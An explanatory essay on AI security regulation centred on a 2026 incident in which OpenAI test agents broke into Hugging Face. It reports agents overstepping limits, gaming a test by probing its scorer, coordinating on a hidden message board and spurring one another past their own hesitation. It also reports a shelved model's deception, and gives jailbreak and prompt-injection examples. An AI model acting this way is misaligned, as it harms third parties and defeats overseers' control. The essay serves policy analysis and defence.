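# Regulating AI systems after security failures: what rules can and cannot achieve

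## AI security failures and the kinds of rule that answer them

AI security regulation consists of the laws and official standards that require companies to protect AI systems from attackers and to keep those systems from causing damage themselves. It borrows from older rules on computer security, product safety and accident reporting, and much of it is still in draft. Governments gave the subject more urgent attention in the second half of 2026. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI systems being tested on its own computers had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records, and Alabama and California then issued subpoenas, according to *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* by Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley. California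 sued in November. Dempsey accepts that much of the new regulatory activity may achieve little but thinks that some of it could have a real effect.

"AI security failure" covers several quite different problems, and whether a rule can help depends on which one occurred. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

### From model to agent

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input text into an output text. Programmers write ordinary software as rules, but AI developers adjust the weights over many rounds of training until the outputs come close to what they want. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that, as a result, nobody, including the designers, can reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, even one that closely resembles its training examples.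 Many models also respond differently to the same input on different occasions. For both reasons, a model that has behaved properly in every test may still misbehave in use.

On its own, a model produces only text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools, so that its output can trigger actions such as sending mail or running code. Rescorla's example is an assistant that books meetings. The user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob, and a program wrapped around the model sends it the request and a description of each available tool. The model responds with specially formatted text that names the calendar-checking tool. The program recognises the format, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model then requests a second tool to send the invitation, and tells the user that the meeting is booked.

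An agent can work without showing the user the steps it takes between a request and its result. A developer can give it a new ability just by adding a tool, and some tools can run any command on the user's computer. An agent's error can therefore delete a file, while the same error in a chatbot would only produce a bad paragraph.

Attackers can exploit this unpredictability. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a homework tutor to give hints but never finished answers. A pupil writes that the deadline has passed and that the teacher has approved full solutions, and the tutor supplies them. The pupil has found a wording that the training did not cover, without breaking into any system. Rescorla describes an arms race between developers and researchers over such wordings, and does not expect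 jailbreaking to become hard in the near future, if ever.

In a prompt injection, text that a model reads, such as an email or web page, makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The victim is usually the user. Suppose that Bob, in the meeting example, has added a line to his calendar telling any AI assistant to book the largest room and order a cake. When the agent fetches the calendar to look for a free hour, the model reads Bob's line with the other entries and follows it, and the user pays for the cake. If the line instead told the assistant to forward the user's mailbox, the result would be data theft. Rescorla lists an email with such an instruction among the risks of agents that read mail.

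### Three kinds of failure

Many failures at AI companies are ordinary security faults, such as a password on a public web page, a server that requires no login, or a network that gives a program access to machines it doesn't need. Security engineers have dealt with such faults for decades, and AI mostly changes how quickly people or AI agents find them.

A jailbreak or a prompt injection can manipulate a model even when every password is secure and every program is up to date, because the attack is in the text that the model is built to process. Rescorla advises treating an agent's behaviour as untrustworthy once the agent takes in anything written by a third party.

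Other failures involve no attacker. In these, a model working on a legitimate task takes a step that nobody authorised. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent started deleting her messages. Specialists often call such cases "safety" failures and reserve "security" for cases with an attacker, though Rescorla concedes that the line blurs. The distinction is least clear for the victim, because a company whose servers an agent has entered has suffered a break-in whether or not anyone intended it.

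Models from more than one developer have taken unauthorised action of this sort. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Dempsey cites one count of tens of thousands of incidents, but it does not show how many caused harm.

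### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability to decide what protections they need before release. One such test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no internet access and no permitted contact between agents. It also switched off some protections that its commercial products carry, to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still reach one shared internal service, from which they installed software packages.

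According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

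On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and decided the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

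On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly visible Hugging Face user credentials and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used such credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 production servers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

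OpenAI got on the right track only after another alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, where, Sabin reports, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's investigators connected the two intrusions on 20 July, and the company publicly disclosed its part the next day. The disclosure does not establish whether any law required it.

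The best evidence on scale comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. In a short summary with the same title, the Redwood investigator attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale (Greenblatt, 2026).

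The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

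The records also show that some agents identified the attack as out of bounds and went ahead. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." A few agents declined to take part.

METR's figures are estimates, though an error of a hundred agents either way would change little. OpenAI set the period under study, and the two organisations agreed on the questions. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. METR also states that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

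### Missing safeguards, and how far old remedies reach

OpenAI identifies several gaps in its safeguards. It ran the tests without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews that restrain its models in commercial use. In a later experiment, restoring the commercial instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works (chain-of-thought monitoring), but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat less convincing because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident and could learn from it.

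The test runs were less isolated than they looked. Many shared one service and, until early July, one set of credentials for it, so a single weakness could give all of them a way out. No one stopped the tests in response to the early warnings. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that a message board existed or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May.

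The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or mitigated the incident (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, *EFF to Lawmakers*, 2026). It urges lawmakers to concentrate on risks that such incidents have demonstrated, and to close the gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

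The EFF's reading is convincing for ordinary security faults. OpenAI's technical report describes isolation, strong authentication and "least privilege" (giving each program only the access it needs) as vital as ever, and the company has since removed the shared service from the test environment. However, the support for this reading comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues also point to METR's investigation, but Greenblatt makes clear that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope.

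Monitoring is a less straightforward example. On 27 June a conventional security tool raised the alarm, and staff correctly identified the source but let the run continue. A rule about who must stop a test, and when, might have changed that decision, whereas it is not clear that better tools would have. OpenAI thinks the attack would have been caught earliest by monitoring the reasoning of AI models, which is not a longstanding practice.

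Unauthorised action without an attacker fits the EFF's reading only in part. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident primarily as a security issue, and later as models resorting to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks, meaning strategies at odds with what their developers intended. Sabin notes that one likely source is training, in which some models had received rewards after getting around obstacles by unintended means. A stronger sandbox does not remove that tendency, but it limits what agents can do as a result, which matters a great deal when 700 of them share it. Even so, the agents got past OpenAI's controls through previously unknown flaws, and the repairs of early July held for about a day. A tighter sandbox would have left them less to attack, but what remained could still have had flaws.

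The incident also does not properly test the reading on manipulated models, because no outside attacker took part. But something very like a prompt injection did occur, with another agent in the attacker's place. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI could in principle have stopped its test agents from reading each other's messages, but the owner of an agent that handles email cannot stop it from reading what strangers write, because that is its job.

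The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that took effect only when a product reached the market would not have covered it. Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute.

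### Bounded and unbounded attack classes

What a rule can achieve against an attack depends on whether a complete defence exists. A bounded attack class is a family of attacks that a fixed, checkable measure can shut out entirely. The standard example is logging in with a factory password shared across devices. If every device ships with its own password, or with none until the owner sets one, no attacker can get in with a shared one. An inspector can confirm the measure by looking at the product. The leaked Hugging Face credentials were the same type of problem, because cancelling a leaked credential defeats every attack that relies on it.

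An unbounded attack class is a family of attacks that cannot all be listed and that no known measure fully prevents. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are examples. A developer can train a model to resist every hostile wording collected so far, but an attacker can then write another. Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to eliminate the risk of such misbehaviour, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Some researchers have proved, under stated assumptions, that certain attacks cannot be fully prevented.

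The boundary between bounded and unbounded classes does not match the three kinds of failure neatly. Ordinary security faults include many bounded classes, but also the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents kept finding. A company can repair each of these flaws once it knows about it, but no list exists of the ones still to be found. Unauthorised action without an attacker poses the same difficulty, because rule-makers cannot list in advance every improper shortcut that a capable agent might find. A class is also unbounded only given present knowledge, and a new defence could make it bounded. Until then, lawmakers can forbid factory passwords and expect them to disappear, but no company knows how to comply with a law that simply forbids successful prompt injection. Lawmakers can realistically require that such attacks succeed less often and do less harm when they succeed.

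Lawmakers have five main ways to respond to AI security failures. A baseline requirement makes every product include or exclude a named feature, for example by banning shared factory passwords. A testing requirement makes developers show how a system performs under examination. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, would make independent safety tests a condition of use. A containment rule limits what an agent can reach and do, so that a manipulated or misbehaving model causes little harm. A reporting duty makes a company disclose a failure to the authorities, so that the authorities and other companies can learn from it. Liability makes companies answer for harm after the fact. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators for criminal as well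 as civil liability, covering both makers and users of advanced models.

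## The case for and against mandatory security

A company that suffers a breach loses money and customers, so it has a reason to protect itself even without a law. The economic case for compulsory security, which predates AI agents, is that this reason is often too weak. Much of the damage can fall on outsiders, and buyers don't pay extra for security because they can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one.

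### Costs that fall on others

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. OpenAI decided how tightly to isolate its test agents in July 2026, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intruders on its servers. Unless a court makes OpenAI pay, Hugging Face's losses do not appear in OpenAI's accounts.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecurity on perverse incentives at least as much as on weak technology. In early 2000, for example, attackers took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect herself, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using her machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

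Varian wanted network operators to bear the cost of denial-of-service attacks that start on their networks, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. *Information Security Economics* recounts that in 2000 Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable "vulnerability credits" modelled on carbon credits. Neither proposal specifies which protection to install. When there is an externality, the people making security decisions do not bear the full cost of those decisions. A mandate is one way to correct that, and liability is another.

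The race to market makes the problem worse. Anderson explains that software markets often reward whoever grows first, because users attract more users and then find it expensive to leave. A company in such a market can rationally decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and leave its customers with the flaws in versions 1 and 2.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof set out the other argument in 1970, using the market for used cars, and Anderson applied it to security. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

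Someone choosing between two AI agents that handle email can easily compare prices and features, but will find it much harder to learn how often a hostile message would take over each agent. A developer who spends heavily on resisting such attacks therefore struggles to charge for it and may lose sales to a cheaper rival. Professional buyers do not necessarily choose better. According to Anderson, managers often knowingly buy inferior products from big-name suppliers to minimize their chance of being fired if something goes wrong.

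Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with used cars because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas sellers of security may be as ignorant as their customers. The post cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of its spending or number of incidents. This criticism seems especially apt for AI, since models are unpredictable even to their developers. But it affects the choice of remedy more than the need for one. A compulsory label might be enough if sellers knew how secure their products were, but a law has to make them find out if they do not.

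### A worked example

A small calculation with made-up figures shows how far a firm's interest can diverge from everyone else's. Let x be the firm's yearly spending on security, in millions of dollars, and let the probability of a breach that year be

p(x) = 0.2·e^(−x)

With no security spending, the risk of a breach is 20%, and each additional $1m removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A breach costs the firm $20m and other people $80m.

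The firm wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss, x + 20·0.2·e^(−x) = x + 4e^(−x). This sum is lowest where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, so 4e^(−x) = 1. The firm therefore spends x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and accepts a 5% risk. Counting everyone's losses changes the 20 to 100, and the new sum, x + 20e^(−x), is lowest at x = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, where the risk is 1%.

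| Security spending ($m) | Risk of a breach | Firm's spending plus its expected loss ($m) | Other people's expected loss ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.00 | 16.00 | 20.00 |
| 1.39 (best for the firm) | 5% | 2.39 | 4.00 | 6.39 |
| 3.00 (best for everyone together) | 1% | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 5.30 | 0.1% | 5.32 | 0.08 | 5.40 |

At the firm's preferred point, the next dollar of spending would save the firm one dollar and other people four. Raising spending to $3.00m leaves the firm about $0.81m worse off and other people $3.20m better off. A firm that considers only its own finances will not do this unless a law, a court or a customer gives it a reason. In the last row, pushing the risk down to 0.1% costs more than it saves, so even the best rule leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains once the required measures are in place.

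The example assumes that the firm and the regulator both know the curve, which nobody does for AI agents, and that attackers do not change their methods in response. It also assumes that the firm spends its money well, but Anderson reports that US banks spent less on security than European banks and suffered much less fraud.

Above all, the example assumes that spending lowers risk smoothly, but some measures work completely or not at all. Suppose a single fix removes the whole 20% risk. The firm will buy it at any price below $4m, its own expected loss, while society as a whole gains at any price below $20m. A mandate then makes a difference only for fixes that cost between $4m and $20m, or cheaper ones the firm has overlooked. Anderson mentions one such fix, a new compiler (the tool that turns written code into a running program), which might remove half of a program's critical flaws if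 they share one cause.

In other cases, extra spending reduces risk very little. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, of which a well-funded defender has found 100,000. If a part-time attacker finds one flaw, there is only a 10% chance that the defender already knows about it. In the worked example, if each million dollars removed less than about 5% of the remaining risk, the best amount to spend would be zero, even counting everyone's losses. Prompt injection and other unbounded attack classes may be closer to this case than to the smooth curve. A law that only requires more spending on a weak defence would then raise costs without reducing risk much.

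### Small firms and established ones

Security rules tend to carry fixed costs, which hurt small firms most. The $3.00m in the example is 0.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $500m a year and 60% for one that takes in $5m. OpenAI made the same point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems, lists the teams, technology, policies and review committees that stricter rules would require, all of which slow development.

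The usual reply is to exempt small firms. SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety disclosures by AI developers, places its main duties on companies with at least $500m in annual revenue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that many of the rules his company has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

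The worked example supports an exemption where a breach could do little harm. If the total loss were $5m or less, the best amount to spend on security would be zero. Yet a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because a start-up can connect a powerful agent to thousands of mailboxes. A small firm also has less to lose, and in the example, one that would go bankrupt after losing $10m would spend only $0.69m and accept a 10% risk of a breach, twice that of the larger firm.

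A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem, but a model below the threshold can still be dangerous in expert hands. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could repair their software before others got hold of the model. Uren's *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* reports that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, then rediscovered flaws that Mythos had found, using older commercial models and open-weight models (which anyone can download, run and alter).

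Critics also suspect that large companies welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's lead adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which he calls "regulatory capture". He also warns that an AI agency would force companies to wait for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China. Kahn responds by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, though Kahn concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier. The analogy is also limited because a restaurant, unlike an AI company, can open without a data centre.

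OpenAI gave new grounds for the suspicion on 21 August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, whose disclosure rules had not covered the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation, and to watch for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls. OpenAI had fought an earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

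Reactions were mixed. Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established companies. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found the company's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

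The changes would probably protect OpenAI from new competitors less than Kimura fears, because the revenue threshold would exempt start-ups unless lawmakers later lowered it. OpenAI is more likely to gain an advantage over its large rivals. It had already begun tightening controls on training and testing, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its rivals do the same. That would help OpenAI commercially, but it would also stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, which is much of the purpose of a mandate. OpenAI's motives are therefore weak evidence about whether the rule is a good one, and Kimura accepts that the commercial advantage and the need for protection can both be real.

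### Rules that go out of date

Lawmakers may also write a poor practice into law, and companies may then keep following it after better methods appear. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules risk entrenching ineffective policies because AI changes so fast, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks.

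Uren, writing before the Hugging Face attack, preferred to wait. The US government was considering reviewing new models before release, and Uren doubted that holding back the newest ones for 90 days would achieve much, given what Provos had done with older ones. He wanted officials to find out first how many unknown software flaws each new model reveals, whether that number is rising, and whether vendors are fixing the flaws.

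SB 53's record so far can support either side. The law was barely a year old when it failed to cover the first major incident of its kind, which suggests that its drafters had prepared for the wrong danger. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blames its narrowness. But Wiener's vetoed bill might not have done better. It would have required safety tests of some models before release, and that requirement might not have covered OpenAI's internal prototype.

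Lawmakers can reduce the danger by writing rules that generate evidence and by revisiting them often. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as this kind of law. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, public bodies check the claims, and the results inform later laws. California must also review the law every year. However, this flexibility gives companies more freedom to choose weak practices.

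Waiting also has a weakness, because a government without the power to demand information may not learn much by watching. Much of the evidence is inside the companies. Outsiders had no way to know about the warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The risk of locking in a bad practice is smallest when the practice has already held up over time, which is one attraction of the advice from Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues to draw on longstanding security methods.

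### Pressure without law

Opponents of mandates can also dispute the economic argument by saying that careless sellers already lose customers, pay more for insurance and damage their reputations. Insurers have money at stake, and Anderson mentions that insurance-industry laboratories test equipment for their member companies. Concern for reputation can influence even the largest firms. Uren recalls that after a US government review board accused Microsoft of a "cascade of security failures", its chief executive told all staff that security was the company's top priority. Salivio (2026) reports in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* that a group of US trade associations asked the government in May 2026 to work with AI developers on voluntary practices.

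The best recent example of restraint comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. OpenAI had made another costly decision earlier that year, after the Hugging Face attack, when it paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a larger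 training run until 28 August.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but thinks no private company should make such decisions alone. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, so at least part of the customer pressure worked against caution. Investors also seemed to react badly to talk of unsafe models, which could push a company either to make its models safer or to say less about their faults.

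OpenAI also sets its own standard for releasing models. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Customers had no obvious way to tell why OpenAI had released one model and shelved the other.

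One company's restraint also does not bind its rivals. OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it need not slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that the pause had not changed their view on the need for government intervention, because only the leading companies are in a position to ease off. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion. Less than three weeks before the shelving, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane wants binding national rules for the handful of companies with the most capable systems.

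The other forms of pressure also have gaps. An insurer can set a fair price only for a risk it can measure, and it has little reason to care about harm to outsiders unless the law makes its client pay for it. Microsoft changed course after an official inquiry, so the market was hardly acting alone. The trade associations themselves describe cyber risk as deeply interconnected across sectors. If so, one company's carelessness endangers many others, as the externality argument holds.

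In 2023 leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments on safety and security to the White House. Such commitments have advantages. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that they are quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well companies kept their promises by scoring 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric. The average score was 52%, or 54% in another version of the study, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

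The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so much of the harm could fall on outsiders, and customers cannot see how well a developer protects its weights. Under both economic arguments, the shortfall should therefore be largest here. The score may understate what companies do, because the researchers counted only public disclosures and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Even so, customers and governments cannot reward a company for defences they cannot see.

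A law does not guarantee compliance either. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied. But the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, while the White House commitments came with no binding rules to ensure that companies kept them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Governor Newsom had also signed bills relating to independent audits.

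## Why some attacks on AI models cannot be fully prevented

A mandate can make a company adopt a defence it would otherwise have skipped, but only if the defence exists. Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. Engineers found one for SQL injection, an older attack on databases that looks very similar, but it does not carry over to language models. The theory starts from the reason why it does not.

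### Separating commands from data

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs part of it as a command. Suppose a library's website builds each command by adding whatever a visitor types to the end of the phrase "find all books by". Typing "Austen" brings up a list of novels, but a visitor who adds a second command after the name, with suitable punctuation, can make the database run that command too, and perhaps get a copy of the membership list.

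The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a name to look up, whatever it contains. SQL injection is therefore a bounded attack class, and an inspector can read a program's code to check whether it uses parameterised queries throughout.

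Rescorla explains that a user may give a language model instructions and a document separately, but the model receives them as a single stream of text. Developers place markers between the parts, but these do not reliably stop the model from confusing one part with another. The model processes the whole stream in the same way, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, describes a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction. A database distinguishes the instructions it runs from the data it stores, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C, a technical director at the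 centre, writes that many experienced security engineers miss this difference.

Developers can scan incoming text for attacks, mark it as data, or train the model to prioritize the real instructions. David C regards all these measures as attempts to separate instructions from data in a technology that has no such separation built in. They can make attacks harder, though blocking known hostile phrases does little.

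In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because programmers cannot fully fix it, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

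In the NCSC statement, David C argues from how today's models work and says only that a complete fix may never come. He also warns that attacks can persist even when defences exist. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010 because few websites had adopted the defences. The attack became rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

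Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this kind of argument into a theorem. They start from a property that a secure agent should have. Let s be the developer's instructions, u some text from an outsider, and C(s, u) the agent's important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool. The property is that

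C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ have the same meaning.

The agent may react to what an email means, but never to irrelevant details of how somebody has written it.

The proof begins with how a model represents text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the list is the same whoever wrote the token. The word "send" therefore starts out with the same numbers in a developer's instructions as in a hostile email. Across three model families, between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' instructions also appeared in a sample of 50,000 user messages.

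Now imagine the best possible detector, which sees only these numbers and has to guess whether they came from the developer or an outsider. If both are equally likely, it guesses wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sources differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). With a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. It is never wrong only if the two sources do not overlap.

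The outsider's text must also influence the model's calculations, since a model that ignored an email could not summarise it. Developers are left with training, but they can train on only a finite number of examples, and people can write the same thing in a practically unlimited number of ways. A model that behaves correctly on the examples may still behave incorrectly on other wordings. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside this shared calculation can guarantee the property.

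The argument is stronger for single tokens than for text in context. A model adjusts each token's numbers according to the surrounding words and the token's position, and the developer's instructions usually come first. Pant and colleagues must assume that the two sources still overlap after this processing. In one small open-weight model, they found that the gap between the sources widened in the early layers and then narrowed. However, their measure can stay well below its maximum even when two sources never overlap, so the result supports the assumption but does not prove it.

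A model might behave correctly on every possible wording even if no one can show this from its training. In the paper's experiment, two small models refused all five prompt injections that the researchers tried, although the attacks changed the length and tone of the replies. The property is also stricter than security requires, because a model that refused a harmless request because of its odd spelling would violate it without hurting anyone. The theorem is most useful as a reason to distrust certificates, since a company cannot prove from an agent's training that the agent will never fail, even if it has not failed so far.

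The result does not cover systems built to keep the two kinds of text separate. A developer could process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of a model, or let an outside program decide which tools the agent may use. Researchers have built an early design, called ASIDE, that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different numbers from the first layer onwards. Pant and colleagues compare the task to containing buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. Containing those took about three decades and several layers of defence. Even perfect separation would not prevent jailbreaks, because they come from users, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

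### The defense trilemma

Another approach leaves the model alone and puts a filter in front of it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. Write f(x) for a score of how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and call the response safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The filter D turns the prompt x into a new prompt D(x). An ideal filter would have three properties:

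- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- It preserves utility, so D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no filter can have all three properties if the set of prompts is "connected", which roughly means all in one piece. They assume that f is continuous too, and that some prompts are safe and others unsafe.

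In a simple case, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each prompt's score equals its position (f(x) = x). Prompts that score below a threshold of 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the filter is continuous, it cannot jump at 0.5, so it must leave the prompt there unchanged too. But that prompt's score is at the threshold, not below it, so the filter is not complete.

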